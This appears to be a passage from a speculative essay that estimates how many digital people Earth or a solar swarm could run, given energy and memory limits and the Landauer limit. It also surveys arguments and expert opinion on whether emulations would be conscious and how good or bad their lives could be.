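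Collectors in a swarm sometimes shade one another. An Earth mass of centimetre-thick collectors on random orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun would catch about 63 per cent of its light. Halving their thickness would double their area and raise this to 86 per cent. In either case, shading doesn't change the order of magnitude.

Spreading matter thinly favours digital minds over biological people. Lacki (2016) calculates in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* that a sphere of habitats with as much matter per square metre as a building wall would need about 60 Earth masses. Collectors and computers can be much lighter because they don't have to hold air or provide floors. Earth's rock and metal also suit them better than the hydrogen and helium that make up most of a giant planet.

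Taking Earth apart would require about 2.5 × 10^32 joules to lift its matter against its own gravity. That is nearly 50 million years of the sunlight that falls on Earth, but only about a week of the Sun's total output. Builders would therefore start with a few solar collectors in space and use the power from these to make more.

Bradbury's nested shells would spread the matter over several distances from the Sun, with each shell made of materials suited to its temperature. *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, another mailing-list post, claims that nested shells could use 80 to 90 per cent of the Sun's energy by passing waste heat from one to the next, compared with about 30 per cent for a single shell. But Wright calculates that one ideal shell near Earth's distance from the Sun could use about 95 per cent.

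His proof that inner shells add nothing at the Landauer limit is short. If the Sun's surface is at temperature T*, a single shell at T2 can erase bits at a rate proportional to

1/T2 − 1/T*

With a hotter shell at T1 inside it, the two together manage

(1/T1 − 1/T*) + (1/T2 − 1/T1)

and T1 cancels out. If the shells convert energy less efficiently than the ideal, adding an inner one makes the total worse.

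Nested shells can still help computers that are far from the limit, if those computers need the same energy per operation at any temperature. An ideal shell at 1,000 kelvin inside one at 300 kelvin would increase the usable energy by about 60 per cent and need less than 1 per cent of the outer shell's area. Wright finds that five shells, the coldest at 10 kelvin, could supply work equal to 3.56 times the Sun's output. But the coldest would need 810,000 times the area of one at 300 kelvin, so Earth's mass spread over it would be only a few nanometres thick.

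Extra matter brings little benefit once a swarm catches most of the light. Doubling the swarm's mass lets it spread out and run colder, but Wright calculates that this adds only about 20 per cent to the computing rate. The first small fraction of the mass adds much more. A millionth of Earth's mass, equal to a layer of rock about 4 metres deep over the planet's surface, could make enough centimetre-thick collectors to catch a millionth of the Sun's output at Earth's distance. That would be more than 2,000 times the sunlight that falls on Earth, and the computers would release their heat into space. People could leave nearly all of the planet intact, including its forests and oceans, if the custodian let them have the light.

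## How many digital people would that allow?

The number of people a digital Earth can run at once is the available power divided by the power each mind needs. Keeping the biosphere limits computers to about 10^15 watts. Converting the planet raises this limit to 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Dismantling the planet to build a swarm around the Sun raises the limit to as much as 3.8 × 10^26 watts, if the custodian lets humanity have all the sunlight.

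On the working assumption, each mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run at the speed of a biological brain. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt data centre full of its 2026 Vera Rubin chips at 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so one mind would take 625 watts. With 8-bit numbers it would take 143 watts, and with 4-bit numbers 50 to 71, but nobody knows whether an emulated brain would work at such low precision. A mind would take 20 watts on a computer as efficient as the brain, 3.4 watts on the best conventional chips that Ho and colleagues think likely, and 2.9 milliwatts on a computer at the Landauer limit.

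The table gives the number of minds alive at one time. The figures in brackets are multiples of the 10^10 biological people who could live well on Earth.

| Hardware | Power per mind | Biosphere kept | Planet converted | Planet dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 chips, 16-bit | 625 W | 1.6 × 10^12 (160) | 2.7 × 10^14 (27,000) | 6 × 10^23 (6 × 10^13) |
| As efficient as the brain | 20 W | 5 × 10^13 (5,000) | 8.5 × 10^15 (850,000) | 2 × 10^25 (2 × 10^15) |
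| Best conventional chips | 3.4 W | 3 × 10^14 (30,000) | 5 × 10^16 (5 million) | 10^26 (10^16) |
| Landauer limit | 2.9 mW | 3.5 × 10^17 (35 million) | 6 × 10^19 (6 billion) | 10^29 (10^19) |

The largest figure agrees with Scharf and Witkowski's calculation that the Sun's light could power at most 10^44 FLOP/s, enough for 10^29 minds. They use the same conversion from FLOPs to bits, so the agreement is a check on the arithmetic but not the assumptions.

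Computers at the Landauer limit could run about six times as many people as Fremlin's heat limit allows, while leaving the biosphere intact. Fremlin's limit requires a planet so hot that it glows orange, but the digital people could share Earth with forests, whales and ten billion biological humans.

The multiples in brackets depend partly on the baseline of ten billion biological people, which is far fewer than Earth could hold. Marchetti's design supports a trillion in comfort on 10 kilowatts each, or 10^16 watts in total. The same power could run 3.5 × 10^18 minds at the Landauer limit, 3.5 million times as many. This ratio is probably a fairer measure of the advantage of being digital, though Marchetti's 10 kilowatts covers a person's whole way of life and the 2.9 milliwatts for a digital mind covers only a brain.

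### Is there enough memory and matter?

The top row of the table ignores the shortage of memory in present computers. NVIDIA's data centre is fast enough for 160,000 minds, but it has at most 42 petabytes of fast memory, which is enough for only 16 to 32 minds at 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes each. Each mind would then use 3 to 6 megawatts, so 10^15 watts could run only 160 to 320 million people on such machines, far fewer than are alive today.

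Adding memory would help, but the processors would also have to read it fast enough. The chips' main memory can deliver 8 × 10^17 bytes per second across the site. If a mind's synapses receive 10^14 spikes per second and each spike requires reading ten bytes, that bandwidth would support about 800 people. Running a mind on 625 watts would require equally efficient chips with far larger and faster memory.

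A mature civilization could presumably do this, and in the first two cases it would have plenty of material. A one-terabyte memory card weighs about a quarter of a gram, so 2 petabytes would weigh half a kilogram. The 6 × 10^19 people on a converted planet would need 3 × 10^19 kilograms of these cards, or about a thousandth of the mass of the Earth's crust. If the biosphere were kept, the cards for 3.5 × 10^17 people would still cover the whole planet about 15 centimetres deep, so people would want denser memory or have to put much of it underground.

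Memory is a tighter constraint if people dismantle the planet. Sharing the Earth's mass among 10^29 minds leaves each with about 50 milligrams for its collector, processors, memory and radiator. Enough memory cards for everyone would weigh roughly ten thousand times as much as the Earth. To fit the memory into 50 milligrams, engineers would have to store each bit in fewer than about 60,000 atoms, and preferably a few thousand, to leave enough matter for the other parts. DNA is far too slow for working memory, but it stores a bit in about 30 atoms, which shows that matter can hold information this densely. A population of 10^29 is therefore possible, but it would require near-perfect memory as well as near-perfect processors.

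### How far the answer could move

Using either end of Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, would move every figure in the table up or down by a factor of 100. Real computers will also use more energy than the Landauer limit. If they use 100 times as much, the populations in the bottom row fall by another factor of 100.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) describes hardware between these extremes. An upload would have a body 7 millimetres tall and a brain made of the tiny mechanical parts that Drexler proposed. It would think about 260 times as fast as a human and use about 16 watts. If its power use fell in proportion to its speed, a mind running at ordinary speed would need about 60 milliwatts, or 20 times the Landauer figure. An Earth with its biosphere intact could power 1.6 × 10^16 such minds.

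If a brain needs a lot of computation and the hardware runs at 100 times the limit, Earth could support 3.5 × 10^13 digital people while keeping its biosphere. That is ten thousand times fewer than the central estimate but 3,500 times the biological baseline. If a brain needs little computation and the hardware is perfect, the number rises to 3.5 × 10^19. Converting the planet would allow 6 × 10^15 people in the first case and 6 × 10^21 in the second.

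Some possibilities fall outside this range. If an emulation had to follow a thousand compartments in every neuron, it would need about 10^20 FLOP/s, and Earth could support only 3.5 trillion people while keeping its biosphere, even at the Landauer limit. At 10^30 FLOP/s, the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range, that number would fall to 350. A computer that needed only 7 bit erasures per FLOP instead of 1,000 could run about 140 times as many minds, and reversible computing could raise the number further. A converted planet that reached Bostrom's 10^42 operations per second could run around 10^27 people if each operation is a FLOP, or 10^24 if one FLOP takes 1,000 operations.

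These errors are independent, so they could partly cancel out or all skew the estimate in the same direction. But a digital Earth would hold fewer people than a biological one only if brains needed much more computing than most of the evidence suggests, or engineers never fixed the memory problem.

The populations in the table would use all the available computing to run minds, leaving none to simulate their surroundings. A detailed virtual world might take more computing to run than the brain that perceives it, although the computer would have to simulate only the parts that someone was looking at.

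### Newberry's estimate

In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates a digital population of about 140 trillion (1.4 × 10^14). He assumes that digital minds get 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight and turn it into conscious life as efficiently as the brain does with energy from food.

Newberry's wattages aren't quite consistent. The main text puts the sunlight at the Earth's surface at 1,730 terawatts and the brain's power at about 20 watts, so one per cent of that sunlight would support fewer than a trillion people. The 140 trillion comes from a footnote that uses 170,000 terawatts and 12 watts. The 170,000 terawatts is correct for the top of the atmosphere, but only about 100,000 reach the surface. With 100,000 terawatts and 20 watts, his method gives 50 trillion people, the same as the table's figure for brain-like efficiency with the biosphere kept. The mistakes change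 his result by less than a factor of three.

His estimate is about 2,500 times lower than the 3.5 × 10^17 people that a living Earth could support at the Landauer limit. The difference comes entirely from the hardware, since his 1 per cent of sunlight is slightly more power than the 10^15 watts allowed here. He mentions that people could design digital minds to waste less energy than emulations do, but his estimate doesn't assume they would. His number seems about right as a conservative estimate of what a living Earth could hold, but it's much too low as a ceiling.

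Newberry also estimates how many people could ever live on Earth. Over a million years, a steady 11 billion biological people per century gives about 10^14 lives, and his digital population gives about 10^18. He chose a million years because mammal species typically last 1 to 10 million years and natural disasters seem unlikely to wipe out humanity much sooner. He considers this conservative because human-made risks could remove at most those million years, while good protection could add hundreds of millions. A custodian that reliably kept humanity alive would provide that protection, so humanity could expect to last far longer than a million years under its care.

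### What people are likely to build first

A planet that could hold 10^17 digital people might have far fewer. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) forecasts the number of digital minds up to 2050. He uses "digital mind" for AI systems that show enough of certain traits, such as lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to learn and flexible intelligence. He leaves open whether they have experiences. Most would be products such as virtual friends and assistants, not human minds in the sense used here.

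Shiller first estimates demand by predicting how many people or firms will adopt each kind of product. Adding up his median forecasts gives 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, about 250 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The mean for 2050 is 12 billion because unlikely futures with enormous numbers of AI workers or simulated people raise it. His high figure of 91 billion assumes that every product reaches the 97.5th percentile of its forecast at once.

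He then estimates supply from the number of AI chips the world might have. In his moderate scenario, the chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s by 2050. At the efficiency of NVIDIA's 2026 data centre, they would need roughly as much power as humanity now uses in total, so the scenario depends on more efficient chips. If 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the computing went to digital minds that each needed as much as a human brain, 3 to 30 million could run at once. If each needed only as much as a small language model, 2 to 23 billion could. The total population could be larger than the number running at once, because a virtual friend, for example, might be active for only six hours a week.

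Shiller concludes that computing probably won't be the main limit, because demand for virtual friends is limited. His median forecast for 2050 is smaller than the biological population and about 250 million times smaller than the Landauer figure for a living Earth. All the computing in his moderate scenario could run about 30 billion minds at 10^15 FLOP/s, so even by 2050 the technology would be far below the physical ceiling. But he is forecasting what customers will buy, and digital humans would have their own reasons to increase their numbers.

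### Would people multiply up to the limit?

Hanson's 1994 essay argues that digital people would multiply if they were free to copy themselves. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as she thinks the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. The copy could even borrow the money for its new brain and body and repay it from its wages.

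The copy faces the same choice, and so do its copies. Each new lawyer lowers the wages of all the others, but someone will keep copying until wages reach the lowest level at which they would still copy themselves. If even a few people reason this way, wages across the profession fall to that level. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of the lawyers still working could be copies of one person.

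Biological populations can't respond this quickly, because children take years to raise and train. A copied adult can start work immediately, so the population can grow as fast as factories produce computers. If one person made a copy every month, and every copy did the same, it would take them just under five years to fill an Earth that kept its biosphere. Starting with ten billion people, it would take about 25 doublings.

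Most people might not want copies of themselves, just as people in many rich countries now have few children. Hanson answers that values can evolve. People who value life even when it is hard or short will make more copies, and the copies will share that attitude. After enough copying, most of the population will descend from those most willing to copy themselves. This part of his argument is hard to dismiss because natural selection can start with only a few such people.

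Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the resulting society in detail. Its emulations, or "ems", crowd into a few hot, dense cities and work most of the time for wages close to subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan writes on Econlib that he and Hanson largely agreed that biological humans could stay rich while a vastly larger number of intelligent machines earned only enough to survive. In another Econlib post, he complains that Hanson tries to reassure readers by saying that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few centuries ago, lived on about as little.

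But this outcome depends on nobody stopping the copying. Hanson writes that uploads would multiply if enough of them want copies, can afford them and "are allowed to" make them. He calls the main limits economic and political. Some families of copies might restrict their own numbers to keep their wages up. A government could limit everyone's copying by licensing the hardware, and so could a custodian that controlled all the power and computers.

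His wage argument also assumes that human work is still valuable. The essay is about a world where people learn to copy brains before they can build human-level AI, and Hanson says that people who owned loyal human-level AIs would have hardly any reason to work. If a custodian did every job better than humans could, nobody could pay for a copy out of the copy's wages. People would live on whatever resources the custodian gave them, and the population would depend largely on the rules for sharing those resources.

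If every person, including every new copy, received an equal share of a fixed total, people who copied themselves would make everyone else poorer, and Hanson's conclusion would follow even without a labour market. If people had to support copies from their own share, someone who made a million copies would impoverish only themselves and those copies. The population could still become huge, but people who wanted to stay comfortable could. Even then, the authorities would need to set a minimum allowance for each mind to prevent people from creating copies that live in misery.

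Enforcement could be intrusive. Hanson worries that pirates could steal a copy of someone and secretly run millions more as tortured slaves. To rule this out, a government would have to know what was running on every sufficiently powerful computer, including people's private ones. That would give it an alarming amount of access to its citizens' minds. A custodian would probably have this access already, so it could prevent a population explosion more easily than a human government could, though it is less clear whether people should be glad of that.

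### More people or more for each

If people can control their numbers, they can choose any population below the ceiling and share the remaining power. The table assumes 10^15 watts and equal shares. The last two columns give each person's share as a multiple of the power needed to run a mind at ordinary speed.

| Population | Power per person | At the Landauer limit | With the best conventional chips |
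|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 100 kW | 35 million | 29,000 |
| 10^12 | 1 kW | 350,000 | 290 |
| 10^14 | 10 W | 3,500 | 2.9 |
| 10^16 | 0.1 W | 35 | Not enough |
| 3.5 × 10^17 | 2.9 mW | 1 | Not enough |

People could use the extra power for richer surroundings, larger minds or faster thought. Ten billion people with computers at the Landauer limit would have enough power to live through about a year every second. They probably couldn't run that fast, because each 0.1-millisecond update of a neuron would have to finish before light could travel a millimetre. But running a thousand times faster would use only a tiny fraction of their power and give them a thousand years of life each calendar year.

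The first few multiples of the computing power a bare mind needs probably matter most. They could provide a pleasant world, some privacy and room for new memories, which could make the difference between a terrible life and a good one. It is much harder to think of how someone would use the last million of a 35-millionfold surplus. Unless the main aim is to extend the lives of people who already exist, this favours a population well above ten billion and well below the ceiling.

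If computers ran at the Landauer limit, an Earth that still had its forests could support 10^14 people, each with 3,500 times the power a mind needs. With the best conventional chips, each person would have less than three times the power a mind needs, and a detailed virtual world might use up the surplus.

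## Would digital lives count, and could they be better than ours?

Population figures for a digital Earth are counts of running emulations. If emulations have no experiences, such as seeing a colour or feeling pain, then on most views they aren't lives, and the correct figure is zero however good the hardware is.

Talking to an emulation wouldn't settle whether it was conscious. An accurate emulation of a person would insist that it was and get annoyed with anyone who doubted it, because the original would have done the same. It would do this whether or not it felt anything, so the evidence has to come from theories about what makes brains conscious. *AI and Consciousness*, a book draft by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, treats this as a disagreement about facts, not about how to use the word "conscious".

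### From neurons to software

Functionalism is the view that a mental state depends on how the parts of a system respond to inputs and to one another, not on what they are made of. If this is right, a sufficiently detailed emulation of a conscious brain would be conscious.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for applying this view to experience. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron would, then replace another, until your whole brain is silicon. Your behaviour never changes. If the silicon brain feels nothing, your experience must have either vanished suddenly, when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, or faded gradually. If it faded, at some stage you saw a faint pink while sincerely insisting that you saw bright red, although nothing was wrong with your attention or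 reasoning. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe, so he concludes that the silicon brain is as conscious as the original.

People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. But the damage also disrupted how their brains work, which the surgeons in the thought experiment avoid doing.

An emulation is less like a biological brain than a silicon brain is, because it doesn't have a separate chip for each neuron. Its processors work through the neurons in turn and keep the results in memory. Chalmers covers this case by imagining a tiny demon doing the job of each neuron. One demon takes over its neighbour's job, then another's, until a single demon runs around the skull doing everything with the help of notes. If no handover affects consciousness, the emulation is conscious too.

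People who reject the conclusion disagree about where the process goes wrong. For the philosopher John Searle and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, it may go wrong as soon as chips replace living cells. Searle, who called his view *biological naturalism*, thought that brains produce consciousness much as stomachs digest food. He thought that simulating this process wouldn't produce consciousness, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

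In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The people outside think he is fluent, but he understands none of the messages. Searle also considered a version close to brain emulation, in which the man opens and closes valves on a network of water pipes arranged like a Chinese speaker's neurons. The man still understands no Chinese, and Searle thought the pipes didn't either.

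The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room is that the man is only one component, so his ignorance is no more evidence about the whole system than a single neuron's ignorance is. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and become the whole system himself. But nobody could memorise the state of 10^14 synapses, so it is hard to trust anyone's intuition about what would happen if he did. The analogy with a simulated storm, which isn't wet, doesn't help much either, because a simulated calculation is a real calculation and the dispute is about whether consciousness is more like a storm or a calculation.

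Seth's recent work gives a more specific reason for doubt. Brains lack the clear division between hardware and software that computers have, because activity in a neuron constantly alters the neuron's structure and chemistry. He also thinks experience is rooted in how the brain regulates a living body, which has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive. He doesn't claim to have proved this, but if he is right, a chip may be unable to replace a neuron even in principle. Neurons exchange gases, nutrients and hormones with their surroundings, and a replacement that did the same might have to be a living cell.

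*Why digital minds could be a big deal* defends functionalism with evidence from ordinary brains. The structure of what people see and hear closely matches how their brains process it, while the activity of individual cells and the levels of chemicals vary a lot without making experience equally erratic. The essay also argues that if consciousness required one specific biological feature, it would be a remarkable coincidence that evolution produced it. These points are reasonable, but they rely on small variations within living brains. Everything known to be conscious is alive, so nobody has observed what happens to experience when something that isn't alive performs the same functions.

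Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies that the problem comes later, when software replaces the separate chips. The theory measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), which is roughly how much the parts of a physical system constrain one another's past and future states, beyond what they would if the system were cut into independent pieces. Neurons in the cortex feed back on one another densely, so Φ is high. A transistor in a conventional processor directly affects only a few others, and the chip counts as many small fragments, each with hardly any Φ. Φ depends on the physical wiring, so no program can raise it. A perfect emulation of you on a conventional computer would therefore not be conscious, although silicon neurons wired like your brain could be.

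In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large, simple grid of logic gates that did nothing useful could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted this, but many others took it as a refutation of his theory. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience.

If integrated information theory is true, people on a digital Earth could be conscious, but its builders would have to give every neuron its own physical component. Even if that hardware were only as efficient as the brain, 10^15 watts could run 5 × 10^13 people. If consciousness requires life, better computers wouldn't help, and Earth could support only its biological carrying capacity.

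Some philosophers think a mind could matter morally without any experiences, perhaps because it has desires that events can satisfy or frustrate. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* gives this idea some weight but does not endorse it. A friendship between two beings who feel nothing seems to lack most of what makes friendship good, so the idea gives little reason to fill Earth with digital people if they turn out to have no experiences.

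### What experts believe

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital-mind researchers, AI experts, forecasters and philosophers. Their median probability that a computer could have experiences in principle was 90 per cent. The median was 88 per cent for brain simulations and 70 per cent for machine-learning systems such as chatbots. Respondents were mostly persuaded by the link between experience and how the brain functions.

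They were less confident about when a conscious computer would exist. The median probability was 50 per cent by 2050. For 2040, it was about 50 per cent among digital-mind researchers and AI experts but 15 per cent among the seven forecasters. Few expected the first conscious computer to be a brain simulation. These forecasts matter little for a mature technology, where the question is whether emulations would be conscious, not how soon they arrive.

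Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered digital minds plausible or important. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed a broader sample of 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The median estimates were a 1 per cent chance that an AI system already had experiences, 25 per cent that one would by 2034, 70 per cent that one would by 2100 and 10 per cent that none ever would. A sample of 825 American adults gave similar forecasts but put the chance of "never" at 25 per cent. Since the questions were about AI systems in general, the answers probably understate confidence that close copies of human brains would have experiences.

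Attendees at two consciousness conferences in 2025 seemed more sceptical. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked them which groups contain some conscious members. Of 247 respondents, 6 per cent chose current AI systems and 39 per cent chose future ones. The survey had no "unsure" option, so many who left out future AI may have been undecided. Functionalism about consciousness was the most popular view among philosophers of mind in a 2020 survey that Caviola and Saad cite, but only 36 per cent accepted or leaned towards it.

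None of these numbers measures consciousness, and the experts could all be mistaken. Still, it seems reasonable to think that a detailed emulation is somewhat more likely than not to be conscious. The replacement argument applies to emulations much more directly than to chatbots, and the objections to it depend on theories that are at least as uncertain as functionalism.

### Multiplying by a probability

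If emulations have a probability *p* of being conscious, then

expected number of conscious minds = p × number of minds running

At the Landauer limit, 3.5 × 10^17 digital people could share Earth with a living biosphere. If *p* is one half, the expected number is 1.75 × 10^17, a negligible difference at this level of precision. Even if *p* is 1 per cent, the expected number is 3.5 × 10^15, or 350,000 times the biological baseline of ten billion people. The expected digital population would fall to ten billion only if *p* were about one in 35 million, or one in 5,000 with hardware as efficient as the brain.

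But the expected number describes an outcome that can't happen. If *p* is 1 per cent, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the 3.5 × 10^17 emulations feels anything, and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. Running more of them doesn't average out the risk, as it would if each had an independent chance of being conscious.

Running emulations while keeping the biosphere carries little risk. Ten billion biological people can go on living, and if the emulations turn out not to be conscious, humanity has used some energy and warmed the planet slightly for nothing. Converting the planet would allow about 170 times as many emulations, but it would sacrifice the forests and most of biological life on the assumption that emulations are conscious. Uncertainty about consciousness is therefore a good reason to keep the biosphere and accept fewer emulations, at least until someone understands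 consciousness much better.

Some people object to this kind of multiplication altogether. Bostrom illustrates their worry with a story in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks this extremely unlikely, so the mugger raises the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Similarly, even for someone almost certain that computers can't feel, a one-in-a-million chance that they can, multiplied by the 10^29 minds a dismantled planet could support, could outweigh every biological person. Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance here, so the answer would depend on a number that was practically made up.

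Refusing to multiply also creates problems. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a series of gambles in which each has 99 per cent of the previous one's chance of success but a vastly larger prize. Most people would take every step, but after a thousand steps they would have exchanged a guaranteed good for a one-in-23,000 chance of an enormous one. To avoid this, they must at some point turn down a prize, however large, because its probability is slightly lower, or accept that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

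This problem is unsolved, but it has little effect on the case of emulations if the surveys are even roughly right, because people routinely act on probabilities of one half or even a tenth. It matters more to a committed follower of Searle, who could reasonably refuse to let a very small chance of being wrong decide what happens to the planet.

### Copies and speed

Bostrom argued in a 2006 paper that if two computers run exactly the same mind through exactly the same day, two experiences take place, not one. In a sufficiently large universe, somebody somewhere probably has a brain in the same state as yours. If duplicates added nothing, we would have to accept the seemingly absurd conclusion that hurting you would create no additional pain, because the same pain would exist anyway.

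Bostrom also argued that the number of experiences might not be a whole number. Engineers could build a computer with two of every component, working in parallel, and gradually disconnect the two sets. The machine would start as one computer with thick wires and end as two computers, with no obvious moment when the second experience begins. He suggested that a fraction of an extra experience could exist in between. This would matter to designers of efficient hardware, because a machine with redundant parts might contain more experience than one without them, even if both ran the same program.

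Even if a duplicate is a second experience, it may be worth less than the first, since some people value variety. But a digital Earth wouldn't need exact duplicates. A mind with 10^16 bits of memory has 2^(10^16) possible states, a number with about three million billion digits. Only a tiny fraction of these would be human minds, but that would still allow for plenty of different people. Copies of one person would also begin to diverge as soon as they had different conversations. Variety is harder to ensure if the population descends from a few people who were very willing to copy themselves, as in Hanson's scenario. The inhabitants would be distinct people, but perhaps too similar to provide much variety.

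Shulman and Bostrom say that a mind running ten times as fast lives ten times as much in the same amount of clock time, because what matters about a longer life is how much the person experiences. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents raised the possibility that well-being depends on clock time instead, in which case running a mind faster would gain nothing.

Experienced time is a much better measure than clock time of how much life a computer supports. A computer that can run a thousand people at ordinary speed could, with enough memory, run a million at a thousandth of that speed. Each would experience just under nine hours in a calendar year. If we measured life by clock time, slowing everyone down would create a thousand times as much of it without any additional thinking or feeling.

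### Can a mind run in reverse?

Reversible computing might allow far more minds than the Landauer limit does, but Aaronson has suggested that such minds might not be conscious. He proposes that a conscious system may have to take part in the arrow of time by constantly leaving irreversible traces in its surroundings. Living brains do this, and so do ordinary computers, which give off heat whenever they erase a bit. A perfectly isolated quantum computer would not, so its operator could run a simulated mind through a thought and then undo every step, leaving no record of the thought anywhere.

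Aaronson presents this as speculation, and a functionalist has little reason to accept it. It would be odd if whether someone feels pain depended on whether the machine's heat can be recovered. If he is right, however, the population estimates for ordinary computing at the Landauer limit still hold, but the much larger populations that depend on reversible computing may not be conscious. Some cases would be borderline, because even a computer that uses Bennett's method has to erase some bits, and nobody knows how many irreversible events would be enough for consciousness.

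When Bennett's method runs a mind backwards to clear the computer's memory, the same states occur in the opposite order. Each state still contains memories of those that came before it in the forward run, and a person in pain would presumably feel the pain at each moment, if they felt anything. One could object that a thought requires earlier states to cause later ones, and here the causation is reversed. But it isn't clear why this should matter, since the basic laws of physics work almost equally well in both directions.

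If the backward run counts, the simplest version of the method doubles the amount of experience. That difference is negligible at this level of precision, but it would be serious for someone who was suffering. The versions that use less memory repeat some steps several times, so the factor would be larger, though whether the repetitions add anything is again the question of duplicates.

### How good could digital lives be?

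Shulman and Bostrom apply a principle of non-discrimination: if two beings function in the same way and have the same experiences, it makes no moral difference what they are made of. A conscious emulation would therefore count as much as the biological person it resembles. They then argue that some digital minds, which they call *super-beneficiaries*, could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, and they list nine ways of making such minds.

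Three of the nine, being cheap to copy, cheap to maintain and able to run fast, increase the amount of life. The population figures and the measure of experienced years already include that increase, so treating these three as improvements in quality would count them twice. The other six might make each year better.

Digital minds might feel pleasure more often and more intensely than humans do. Human feelings evolved because they helped people reproduce. Hunger limits the pleasure of eating, and people get bored of most things that happen often enough. Designers of new minds could relax these limits and remove much of the pain. They might also create pleasures more intense than any a human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal improves that chance nearly as much. Natural selection would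 therefore have favored making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, but a designer could make them equally strong.

Biological people could have some of this too. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation, feels almost no pain or anxiety and has lived a fairly ordinary life, though she sometimes burns herself without noticing. A custodian with excellent medicine could presumably offer everyone something similar while better protecting them from such injuries. Shulman and Bostrom accept that biological humans could become much happier, but they expect existing brains to be harder to change, and radical changes might destroy the person they were meant to help. An upload who wanted to remain the same person would face that risk as well. The largest gains would go to new people, perhaps only those who were no longer very human.

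If a good life means getting what one wants, digital minds could be better off than us in two more ways. A designer could create a mind whose greatest wish is that there be at least fourteen stars, and keeping it permanently satisfied would take almost no resources. This looks more like a problem for that theory of a good life than a way to improve the world, and some philosophers exclude such preferences as unreasonable. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could just as easily want love, knowledge and achievement, and find them in a virtual world.

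Very strong preferences are harder even to define. In standard decision theory, a utility function *u* describes the same choices as *au* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by a million doesn't change what they would choose, so you can't tell from their choices alone that they want things a million times as much as you do.

Other theories hold that goods such as friendship and achievement make a life better, however the person feels about them. Digital people could maintain more deep friendships, and for longer, or pursue projects too elaborate for anyone with a normal attention span. This seems the most appealing of these possibilities because it extends what people already value rather than replacing it with stronger feelings.

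The last of the nine is the size of the mind. Suppose a mind's well-being grows in proportion to its computing power raised to some exponent. If the exponent is one half, dividing one human mind's computing power among a million tiny minds would produce a thousand times as much well-being. If the exponent is one and a half, pooling the computing power of a million human minds into one giant mind would also increase total well-being a thousandfold. Human-sized minds would be best only by coincidence. Even then, parts of the human brain might be unnecessary, since blind people are just as conscious as people with sharp sight and matter just as much.

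These calculations require a common scale for the well-being of very different minds, and there may not be one. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that anybody could compare a digital mind's capacity for well-being with a human's, or that it is legitimate to add up the well-being of different individuals. Caviola and Saad also asked what share of digital well-being would come from minds with more than a thousand times the human capacity, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5 per cent, and the most common was zero. These forecasts concern early technology, but they suggest that even sympathetic experts don't assume there will be super-beneficiaries.

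Digital humans are the easiest digital minds to compare with us. If an emulation is conscious and its brain is doing what yours does when you enjoy a swim, it is probably enjoying its virtual swim about as much. So it is reasonable to expect digital lives at least as good as the best biological ones, without disease, ageing or much unwanted pain. Claims that they could be thousands of times better depend on disputed theories about much stranger minds, so we shouldn't multiply the population figures by such numbers.

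### How bad could they be?

The features that could make digital lives better could also make them worse. Designers who can create more intense pleasure than anyone has felt can also create more intense pain. A mind running a thousand times as fast as a brain could suffer for a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, longer than a biological body could survive.

At this scale, even rare failures would also affect a huge number of people. If one in a thousand of the 3.5 × 10^17 people on a living Earth were miserable, that would be 3.5 × 10^14 people, or 35,000 for every person in the biological baseline. Someone who thinks that preventing terrible lives matters much more than creating good ones might reasonably prefer not to build this world.

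Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to predict whether digital minds' well-being would be positive or negative overall ten years later. Of the 52 who answered, 20 per cent expected it to be negative, and the median forecast was slightly positive. The pessimists feared painful training, monotonous work and owners who didn't believe the minds could feel anything. The optimists thought that developers might design the minds to be happy, or that the minds could alter their own unpleasant states.

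Ordinary people might not do much to protect digital minds. Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for protecting AI systems with experiences than for protecting animals or the environment. Digital humans would probably get more sympathy than AI systems, since they could have familiar faces and biological relatives, but sceptics could still dismiss their complaints as the output of a program.

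A custodian would remove some of these dangers. Nobody would need human labour, so there would be little to gain from forcing digital humans to work or deleting outdated ones. The custodian could also enforce a right for everyone to control their own pain and to stop running if they wished. But its subjects couldn't make it respect that right. Unlike a biological person, a digital one can't escape, even by dying, unless the computer's operator allows it.

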